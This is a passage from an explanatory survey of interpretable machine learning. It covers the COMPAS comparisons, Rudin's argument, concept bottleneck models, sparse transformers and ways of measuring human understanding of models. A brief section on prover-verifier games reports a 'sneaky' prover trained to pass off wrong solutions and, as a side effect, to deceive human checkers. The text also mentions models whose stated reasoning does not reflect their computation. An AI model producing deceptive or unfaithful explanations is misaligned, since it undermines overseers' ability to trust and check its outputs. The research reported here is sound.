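- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). COMPAS made correct predictions for 65.4 percent of the defendants. A linear formula using only age and the number of prior convictions was correct for 66.8 percent, and a more flexible black box using seven attributes was correct for 65.2 percent. INSEAD Knowledge cites the case as evidence that a complex black box is not always better than a simple model.

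The simple models matched COMPAS, but all these figures are low. About 45 percent of the defendants were arrested again, so predicting "no new arrest" for everyone would be right about 55 percent of the time. The labels record arrests, which depend on the police as well as the defendant, so a rule list that predicts arrests accurately may still be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

The company that owns COMPAS replied that critics had misunderstood the score when they described it as a formula with 137 inputs. Most of these inputs belong to a questionnaire about a defendant's needs, and the company said that the risk score uses only six. If so, COMPAS may be a fairly simple formula that is a black box only because it is secret. The comparison is then weak evidence about the accuracy of complex models. Dressel and Farid's flexible model is better evidence, as are the small trees that Boner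 and colleagues found to match black boxes on data of this kind.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued more generally that when a dataset's attributes are meaningful, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once the analyst has prepared the data properly. She also objected to the usual practice of keeping the black box and attaching a simpler explanation to it. The explanation must disagree with the black box in some cases, because otherwise the explanation could replace the black box, and a defendant cannot know whether his case is one of them.

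Her other reasons concern how people use a model. A judge may know something about a defendant that the data leaves out, but can't adjust a secret score for it without knowing what the score already includes. Clerks also make mistakes entering data, and these are hard to find when nobody can see how an entry affects the result. With the rule list above, a defendant could point out that he has three prior offences, not four.

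Rudin made two proposals. The stronger one is that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. The later survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* turns the stronger proposal into the principle that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible".

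In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that medical AI should be carefully tested for accuracy and reliability rather than required to be interpretable. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, relying on trials that show the benefit. London feared that requiring interpretable systems could harm patients if those systems were less accurate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point by posing a choice between a black-box robot surgeon that cures 90 percent of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 percent. Rudin and colleagues answer that the choice disappears once someone builds a readable robot surgeon, which is true but doesn't help patients who need the operation before then.

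London and Rudin disagree less than it first appears, because Rudin's stronger proposal applies only when a readable model is equally accurate, while London's objection applies only when it is less accurate. So which of them is right about a particular decision depends on measurements like those above. On reoffending and credit data, the measurements mostly support Rudin. They support her less on data with strong interactions or very many cases, and foundation models have made exact equality rarer. Drug trials are also a weaker precedent than London suggests, because many hospitals and courts adopt predictive models after testing them only on old records.

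### What a small loss means in use

Whether a readable model's small loss of accuracy matters depends on how many more mistakes it makes and what kind they are. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a model of loan default that was just under 1 percent less accurate than a black box and simple enough for an average bank customer to understand. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, losing a full percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong predictions. If the lender refuses 1,000 people who would have repaid, it loses some interest and the applicants go without loans, but if it approves 1,000 loans that fail, it may lose most of the money it lent.

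A difference in AUC is harder to translate into decisions. Selbæk and Hammer's figures of 0.917 and 0.900 mean that out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes rank 83 the wrong way round and the GAM 100. The GAM makes a fifth more ranking errors, but these may change few decisions or many. If a clinic can treat only the 50 patients with the highest scores, the difference matters only if the two models choose different patients.

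A one-point difference in accuracy can also be due to chance. Suppose a black box and a readable model are tested on the same 1,000 cases and give different predictions for 50 of them. The black box is right in 30 of those cases and the readable model in 20, so the black box is one point more accurate. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. Leaderboards reduce this problem by combining many datasets, but a hospital choosing a model for its own patients has only one dataset.

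Next year's patients may also differ from those in the records. Billa and colleagues simulated this by testing models on cases with a different mix of outcomes from the training data. When the models had to predict a quantity, EBMs and symbolic regression stayed at the top of the ranking, but single trees and polynomial formulas fell. TabArena, by contrast, splits its data at random, so the training and test cases come from the same source. A one-point lead there may not hold after a change in the patients, the equipment or the way nurses fill in a form.

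## Does the trade-off hold for images, text and language models?

The comparisons above started from tables with named columns, such as rainfall or the number of prior offences. Somebody had already chosen what to record, and that choice is part of the learning. A photograph, like Breiman's handwritten digits, arrives as a grid of brightness values that mean little individually, and a language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that pixel values can also vary without visibly changing the picture, so an explanation based on them may vary too.

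The arrangement of the values matters too. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) explain in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that any two columns of a table can be swapped without losing information, which is why models that treat each column separately remain competitive on tables. Swapping the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence does destroy information. If a chair in a photograph moves slightly to the left, many pixels change value, but the photograph still shows the same chair. A GAM with one curve per pixel cannot represent "chair". A readable model of images, and of most text, first needs a vocabulary of things that a person would name, and its accuracy depends on how good that vocabulary is.

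### Star ratings from the words of a review

The trade-off is milder for text, because many words are already concepts. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) predicted star ratings from 40,000 Amazon reviews in four product categories. Each rating from one to five was equally common, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

The most readable method was VADER, a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words with a few rules for combining them. The least readable was BERT, a language model from 2018, in a version already trained to rate product reviews. Several methods in between learned from word counts that gave less weight to words found in most reviews.

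| Method | Phones | Office products | Automotive | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 28.8% | 31.9% | 27.9% | 24.9% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 48.1% | 53.8% | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Neural network on word counts | 48.8% | 54.6% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| BERT | 53.8% | 55.8% | 55.1% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression with BERT's rating added | 53.7% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 54.3% |

Logistic regression is about four points less accurate than BERT on average, and only two points less accurate on office products. The neural network is barely more accurate than logistic regression on the same word counts, so BERT's lead probably comes from how it represents the text. But a less readable representation doesn't always improve accuracy. When the researchers replaced the counts with Word2Vec, which turns each word into a list of learned numbers, logistic regression's accuracy fell to between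 42 and 48 percent.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy tends to rise as interpretability falls, with many exceptions. Their accuracy figures are more useful than their interpretability score. Ratings by 20 experts make up 60 percent of that score, and the parameter count relative to BERT's 183.7 million makes up the rest. The neural network has only 67,845 parameters, so the second part is practically zero for every model except BERT. They also list logistic regression as having three parameters, although a linear model of word counts needs at least one weight for every word.

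The four-point gap may be wider today, because language models have improved greatly since BERT. But ratings are noisy (two buyers may write the same sentence, and one give three stars and the other four), which limits how accurate any model can be. Logistic regression on words only partly fits Michalski's postulate, because its parts have names but a weighted sum of thousands of them is too large to understand as a single chunk.

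### Concept bottleneck models

For images, researchers can supply the vocabulary themselves. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

image x → concepts ĉ = g(x) → answer ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match labels from people. One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to recognise 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

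They trained the two steps in three ways. "Independent" training fits f to the true concepts and g to the images separately. "Sequential" training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, mistakes included. "Joint" training fits both at once, minimising

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts,

so a small λ lets the program sacrifice correct concepts for correct answers.

| Model | Knees: typical error, in grades | Birds: share misclassified |
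|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate. Radiologists assign the grade by looking at these concepts, so the list left out little that mattered. The bottleneck also needed less data, as learning theory would suggest for a well-chosen restriction. The sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched the standard network trained on all of them. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points.

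The concepts also made the model less easily misled by backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 62.7 percent of the birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck 48.2 percent. A user can also correct the concepts the model predicts. Replacing just two of them with their true values cut the typical error on the knee task from over 0.4 to about 0.3, although the corrections came from existing records and no radiologist worked with the model.

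Such a model is only partly readable. Its concepts meet most of the postulate, since they are symbolic, have ordinary names and, in the knee model, come from the experts' own practice. The step from image to concepts remains a black box. In the knee model, even the step from concepts to grade was a small three-layer neural network, though a single linear layer gave similar accuracy. The bird model's last step was linear, with 112 weights for each of 200 species, or 22,400 in all.

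### What leaks through the bottleneck

A concept unit can also encode information beyond its concept, a problem called leakage. Suppose a soybean model's output for "spotted leaves" is about 0.91 for plants with downy mildew and 0.97 for plants with another disease that also causes spots. Both count as "yes", so the model predicts the concept correctly for both diseases. But the last step of the model can use the difference to tell the diseases apart, and a pathologist who reads only "yes" for "spotted leaves" will not see how it did so.

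Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual design is not a real bottleneck, because training makes each unit predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. There was already a hint of this in 2020, when Koh's team trained a joint knee model with a λ of only 0.01 and found that replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. The joint bird model used the same λ, so part of its lead over the sequential one may be due to leakage. If so, the true loss of accuracy from the bottleneck on birds is closer to seven points than to two.

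Almudévar's team proposes adding a penalty for any information a unit carries beyond its concept. *Chat-CBM* (2025) instead passes the concepts as words to a language model, which then gives the answer. Using words leaves no decimals that could carry extra information. However, if the list of concepts is incomplete, whatever it omits is lost. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), this is why strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy. Designers can relax them by describing each concept with several numbers instead of one, or by adding an unnamed channel beside the concepts. Both changes recover accuracy by letting unnamed information through. There is little need to choose between accuracy and readable structure when the list is complete, as it was for the knees, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts in ordinary text.

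### A language model with 33,732 concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs tried to build such a list by machine in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They had a language model tag millions of passages with topics, which gave nearly 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries. A smaller model used it to label the training text for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

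Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, its internal state h is a long list of numbers. The concept layer splits this state into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept adds its own learned direction to h, multiplied by how active the concept is. The unknown concepts work the same way, but there are many more of them and they have no labels. Since the score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, it splits exactly into contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder. If the score for "goal" is 9, for example, 3 might come from known concepts such as football, 5 from unknown ones and 1 from the remainder. A user can see how much football contributed and reduce it.

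The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the parts always add up to h and the layer alone blocks nothing. Training has to push the model towards the concepts, partly by randomly deleting some of the remainder. To limit leakage, the program also replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones for part of the training. Madsen and colleagues report that 87.6 percent of the contributions to Steerling-8B's word scores pass through concepts, but this figure includes unknown concepts. In the example with "goal", the figure would be 8/9, or 89 percent, although named concepts account for only a third of the score.

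They also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine people saw only the words most typical of passages with a given label and had to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses, a doubtful one in 27 percent and none in 17 percent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine's names at 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. This supports the names as descriptions of the labelled passages, but does not show whether each concept's direction inside Steerling-8B matches its name. A language model judged that match, and its scores averaged 3.77 out of 5.

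The cost in accuracy is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B scores within roughly 10 percent of the average of similar open models, but those models had 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with concepts. A cleaner comparison comes from much smaller models that the team trained with and without the concept layer. From these the researchers conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed cost that does not grow with scale. The smallest models were an awkward test, though, because the layer made up about 89 percent of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4 percent of Steerling-8B. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes their models with concepts appear to improve faster than they really do. Steerling-8B itself did slightly worse than their best formula predicted, with a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61. (Loss measures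 how improbable the model considered the correct words, so lower is better.)

The model's named concepts meet the postulate's requirement for chunks that translate into words, but the model as a whole does not, because a reader gets a ranked list of concepts for each passage and no general rule about when football leads to "goal". Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this. They guarantee answers to particular questions about an output and do not claim that a person can understand the entire model.

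### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Another approach lets the model learn its own concepts but keeps the connections few enough to trace. Modern language models are transformers, networks in which each layer passes information between the tokens of a text and then transforms it. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next step, and a single neuron responds to many unrelated things.

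In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

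To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that can still do it. The program freezes every unit outside the circuit at its average value, which removes the information it would normally carry. It stops when the circuit reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between its units. They average the sizes with a geometric mean so that one huge circuit does not dominate. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges average 100 rather than the 505 an ordinary mean would give.

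The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component finds the position of the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. For nested lists, the model averages the number of opening brackets over the text instead of counting them. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

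At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Accuracy enters the comparison in two ways:

- In a model of fixed total size, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions.
- With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a larger model has both smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same connections are spread over more neurons.

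Making sparse models larger can recover the lost capability, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the strongest ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same limit.

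A variant that takes less compute limits how many neurons are active at once, without restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to respond to any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would respond to new passages. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for random guessing. But the sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. According to a formula the researchers fitted to 35 models, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Nobody has shown that this holds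 for models much larger than theirs, which had five layers.

Small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" female ones, so it can evidently assemble a mechanism that the model never used. That circuit had about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

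In another test, the model had to match "him" or "her" to the first of two names. The search used only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name instead. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Drori set deleted units to zero rather than to their averages, and suspects that averages would have given more faithful but much larger circuits. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, so sparse training may still be sound.

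Sparse transformers satisfy less of the postulate than bottlenecks do. Their units are identified only by number, so a person has to work out that one of them detects quotation marks. Gao's team interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. Their description of the quotation-mark circuit resembles what a programmer might write and uses both the presence and the sign of a signal, but it covers only one small behaviour of the model.

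### Solutions that people can check

A language model's internal workings may matter less if a person can check what it writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems can make its written solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging the heavily trained model's solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

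Their remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions from both, and the game continues.

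The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality. During training, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training themselves. They also became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check might avoid this loss.

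Such a solution fits the wording of the postulate well, because it is in natural language, proceeds in small steps and can look much like a teacher's. But Michalski asked for a description of what the machine had learned, and a worked solution covers only one problem and may not show how the model reached the answer. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which models produced plausible reasoning that did not reflect the computation behind the answer. This may be harmless for a mathematics problem, because readers can check the solution without knowing how the model found it, but they have no similar way to check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

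### Readable models written by language models

Language models can also write the vocabulary of a readable model, or the whole model, for other kinds of data. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Language in a Bottle*, used GPT-3 to write short descriptions of the classes in an image dataset. A second network scored how well each description fitted an image, and a linear model predicted the class from the scores. On eleven datasets with one training image per class, this model was 11.7 percent more accurate than a linear model on the second network's own unnamed features. With more images, the two were about equal. The method doesn't need labels supplied by people, which are the main expense of a concept bottleneck, but its scores are only a network's estimates of how well the descriptions fit.

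The same idea works for tables. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a dataset and asked it for Python code that computes new columns, with a comment on why each might help. Their program, CAAFE, keeps a column only if it improves predictions on held-out cases. Across 14 datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.822, about as much as it would from replacing logistic regression with a random forest. The readable columns increased accuracy, although the model that used them, TabPFN, is a black box.

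Both methods supply the names that predicate invention lacked. For example, a language model would call Metagol's p1 "parent" and explain the choice. But the name may be wrong, and readers are less likely to notice a plausible wrong name than a meaningless one like p1. Somebody therefore has to test the description against data the language model has not seen.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, built such a test for descriptions of single weights. Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. It gives the most affected passages to a language model, which writes short Python functions that should return true wherever the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

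The program then tests each function by restoring the weight only where the function is true. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the function is true reduces that increase to 1, the function recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 8, those other positions recover 20 percent. The score is the lower of 90 and 100 − 20 = 80, so this function scores 80 and passes the threshold of 75. A function that is true at more than half of all positions fails automatically, because a function that is always true would otherwise recover the whole effect.

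On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in Drori's had a description that passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. The descriptions are short symbolic functions that are easy to put into words. This is the only case here in which a program checked every description against new data before anyone relied on it. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no description that passed reliably, and each one describes when a weight matters but not what it does then.

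## How can understanding of a model be measured?

A program can check a description against new data, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's did for single weights, but it can't show that a person has understood the description. For a long time researchers mostly relied on their own judgement, or as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, put it, on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the alternatives into three levels, from cheap to expensive:

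- **Functionally grounded** evaluation needs no people. The researcher computes a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of leaves in a tree.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation gives people a simplified task. Laypeople might study a small tree and predict what it will output.
- **Application-grounded** evaluation observes the intended users at their real work, for example doctors who diagnose patients with the model's help.

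Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a measure that doesn't involve testing people appropriate mainly after experiments with people have supported it. For example, counting a decision tree's leaves makes sense once experiments have shown that people cope better with fewer leaves. They also want the evidence to match the claim, so a researcher who says a model helps doctors should test it with doctors.

### Counting rules, leaves and conditions

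A program can count a model's parts during training, so methods such as optimal sparse trees use these counts as penalties. Muggleton and colleagues call their count of symbols textual complexity. These counts measure how much there is to read, which is only part of what makes a model hard to understand.

According to *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), a few long rules are harder to understand than many short ones of the same total size. Two rules of six conditions each, for example, would be harder than six rules of two. A short definition can also be difficult. Without the concept of a parent, defining "ancestor" takes 30 symbols and defining "great-grandparent" takes 96, yet students scored lowest on "ancestor", presumably because its definition refers to itself. The size of a whole tree is also a poor guide to the size of the part a reader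 needs. If a tree tests whether an animal gives milk and then whether it has feathers, those two tests are enough to identify a bird, however many leaves the rest of the tree has.

### Conditions that make no difference

Even a single path can include conditions that seem to matter but don't, such as the rainfall condition in the soybean tree. *No silver bullet* (2023), by Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev, builds a general criticism of readable models from cases like this.

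The two researchers want each prediction to be explained by a set of attributes that is both sufficient and irreducible. The set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whenever those attributes keep their values, whatever happens to the others. It is irreducible if removing any attribute would make it insufficient. For a soybean plant with high rainfall, warm weather and clear leaves, temperature and leaves together are sufficient, because the tree classifies the plant as healthy at its first question if rainfall is low and at its last if rainfall is normal or high. The set is also irreducible, because the tree would classify the plant as diseased if the weather turned cool or the leaves became spotted.

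Longer paths can contain far more redundancy. Suppose a plant is diseased if it has any of ten symptoms, and a tree asks about them one at a time. A plant with only the tenth symptom gets nine answers of "no" and one of "yes". The "yes" alone is enough for the diagnosis, so 90 percent of the path is redundant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example from a published tree for noughts and crosses, where two of the five conditions on a path are enough for the prediction. They confirm this by checking all eight combinations of the other three. They doubt that most people could see it by looking at the tree.

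Rule lists have a different problem, because the rule that applies to a case doesn't show why the earlier rules didn't apply. In the CORELS list for reoffending, a 40-year-old man with one prior offence reaches the last line, "otherwise, predict no new arrest". He gets this prediction because of his age and number of prior offences, but the line includes neither.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a model comprehensible if a person can find a sufficient and irreducible set of conditions for a prediction just by inspecting the model. They used a program to measure the share of conditions a reader could drop from the obvious explanation. On the worst datasets, the average was about 60 percent for one kind of optimised tree and 50 percent for rule lists. On many datasets, though, the explanations of some predictions had no redundant conditions.

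This is good evidence that a path is often not the shortest correct reason for a prediction. It is weaker evidence that people can't understand trees, since the study involved no human readers, and somebody who answers all ten questions about symptoms still gets the right diagnosis. Redundant conditions can mislead a reader who draws conclusions from the path, for example that rainfall contributed to a plant's good health. A program can usually prevent this by removing those conditions, which takes a fraction of a second.

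### Asking people for their opinion

Asking people whether they understand a model takes little extra effort. They can compare two explanations and pick the better one, or rate a single model on a scale. A scale is more informative if its points are clearly defined. In the survey that Piltaver and colleagues designed, a tree is "very easy to comprehend" if readers can use it at once, remember it easily and explain it to someone else without looking at it. It is "very difficult" if they can explain it only when both people have it in front of them.

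Comprehensibility ratings are opinions, and they may reflect plausibility, which is how readily a person accepts a model as a convincing explanation, whether or not they can apply it. Piltaver and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which people rated some simple trees as hard to comprehend, probably because the trees contradicted what they already knew.

Ratings can also fail when an explanation is partly wrong, which is when a reader most needs a warning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of artificial signals, with highlighting meant to show which part of each signal a simulated AI had used. The highlighting was fully correct for some participants and overlapped with the true region by 85, 70 or 55 percent for others. People's ratings matched their ability to predict the AI's decisions only when the highlighting was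 fully correct.

### Applying a model to new cases

Muggleton and colleagues based their definition of comprehensibility on reading tests in which schoolchildren read a passage and then answer questions about it. A program's comprehensibility to a group of people is the average accuracy with which they use it to classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight" of the program. The new cases should be a random sample from the program's domain.

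The same notation makes Michie's ultra-strong criterion precise. Let E be a set of examples and M(E) the program that a machine learns from them. C(S, E) is people's accuracy after they study only the examples, and C(S, M(E)) is their accuracy after they study the learned program. The machine meets the criterion if

C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

To estimate these quantities, the researchers gave students seven questions about each relation. Five were statements about two named people, to which the student could answer "true", "false" or "don't know". The other two asked who stood in the relation to a named person, with four possible answers plus "don't know". A student who guesses every time can expect

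5 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 3.0

correct answers. A score of 5 out of 7 is therefore only halfway between guessing and a perfect result. About one guesser in eight would score 5 or more, so the average of a group means much more than the score of one person.

The option "don't know" complicates this baseline because it earns no points. A confused student would score 0 by always choosing it but about 3 by guessing. A group average below 3 can therefore mean that students were cautious, not that they misread the rules. Muggleton and colleagues excluded six students who answered "don't know" more than half the time.

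The baseline also assumes that people spread their guesses evenly. In the printed test for "grandparent", four of the five statements are true, and the correct answer to each of the other two questions is the one that lists two people. A student who agreed with every statement and always picked the longest answer would score 6 out of 7. The problem would be worse with a truly random sample of cases, because only 16 of the 272 ordered pairs in the 17-person family tree are a grandparent and grandchild. Someone who answered "false" to every pair would be right 94 percent of the time.

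The experiment also departed from the definition because the students saw the rules again when the questions began, so it tested reading more than memory. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested people with and without the explanation in view and found that a decision tree was harder to recall than to read.

One way to measure understanding is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the output is a number, the score is the difference between the person's prediction and the model's. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to predict the prices a linear formula would give for New York apartments. Someone who guessed $900,000 when the formula gave $1 million had an error of $100,000.

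People who know the subject can do well at forward simulation without any knowledge of the model. Suppose a model for a yes/no diagnosis is right 90 percent of the time, and a doctor who has never seen it is right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same answer in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of cases, so the doctor would seem to understand the model fairly well. Researchers can measure this effect with a control group that never sees the model. They can also hide the subject. Bin Rawshan and colleagues relabelled poisonous and edible mushrooms as "Type 1" and "Type 2", and Baer and colleagues used artificial signals that nobody could know anything about beforehand.

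Hiding the subject does not remove every false success, because some of the people Baer and colleagues tested predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. In the same study, less accurate highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. On a yes/no task, the average is 75 percent if everyone is right three times in four, and also if half the group has worked out the rule and the other half is guessing. C(S, P) is an average, so it has the same value in both cases.

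Understanding is also harder to measure when the readable model only approximates a black box. The trees and weights that Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed to people approximated neural networks. Wherever the tree and the network disagree, a person who applies the tree perfectly will mispredict the network. Researchers have to choose between asking people about the tree, which tests whether they understood the explanation, and asking about the network, where their answers also depend on the explanation's fidelity.

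### Changing the inputs

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output, then says what would have to change for the output to be different. This is close to the "what if" question that Weld considered the best test of understanding. Bin Rawshan and colleagues let people change only one attribute and told them to change it as little as possible. Without such an instruction, people could often succeed by moving a slider to its limit.

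These questions need careful marking because more than one single change may be correct, or none. In the soybean tree, a healthy plant with high rainfall, warm weather and clear leaves would count as diseased if either the weather turned cool or the leaves became spotted. If the same plant had low rainfall, no single change would work, since more rain would still leave it healthy. People also tend to do worse on these questions than on forward simulation, because they have to reason backwards from the output, so a lower score does not by itself mean that they understand the model less well.

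Piltaver and colleagues combined several kinds of question in a survey about trees that classify animals:

| Task | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Gives the class that the tree assigns to an animal | An animal without milk but with feathers is a bird |
| Explain | Says which attributes must change, and which must stay the same, for another class | For a fish to count as an amphibian, it must lose its fins but stay aquatic and keep its backbone |
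| Validate | Says whether the tree agrees with a statement | "Reptiles are aquatic and have no feathers" |
| Discover | Finds a property that is unusual for a class | Laying eggs is unusual for a mammal |

Classifying is forward simulation, and explaining is a form of counterfactual simulation. The validating and discovering tasks test whether a reader can get general knowledge about animals from the tree, which is closer to what Michalski wanted from a learned description. People rated the trees and compared different drawings of them after doing all four tasks, so their opinions had some basis in experience.

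To guard against distortions, the survey also begins each task with a practice question on another subject, because people are slow on their first question. It gives each person the questions in a different order, so that every question appears equally often in every position, and it uses trees with 3 to 10 leaves.

In a second paper with the same main title, Piltaver and colleagues tried the survey on 18 students and teaching assistants, who correctly answered 98.1 percent of the classification questions, 92.0 percent of the explanation questions, 96.4 percent of the validation questions and 62.5 percent of the discovery questions. These figures are hard to compare because someone guessing would get half the validation questions right but almost none of the explanation questions, which can require a separate choice for each of several attributes. The classification questions were also too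 easy to distinguish clear trees from confusing ones. In the printed example, the animal has hair and four legs and produces milk, so few people would need the tree to classify it as a mammal.

The discovery questions had the opposite problem. Some people rated them as easy but got almost all of them wrong, so they had evidently misunderstood the task. Their low scores are evidence of unclear instructions, not evidence about the trees.

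### Time and names

When nearly everyone answers correctly, the time they take can still show which models are harder. Muggleton and colleagues define the inspection time T(S, P) as the average time that people from a population S study a program P before applying it. In Piltaver's trial, the time people needed for a correct answer rose with the difficulty they reported, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 in the four tasks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In the classification task, the share of correct answers was almost unrelated to reported difficulty.

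Time is a less reliable proxy for accuracy. Muggleton and colleagues found a correlation of −0.38 between time and score, so faster students tended to score higher, but differences in time account for only about 14 percent of the variation in scores. People who give up also finish quickly. Recorded times include the time spent entering answers, too. Piltaver and colleagues estimated that choosing from a menu took between 1 and 2.5 seconds, so a question with six menus includes up to 15 seconds of clicking. Muggleton's students all worked through four relations in the same order and got faster with practice, which makes the later relations look easier than they were.

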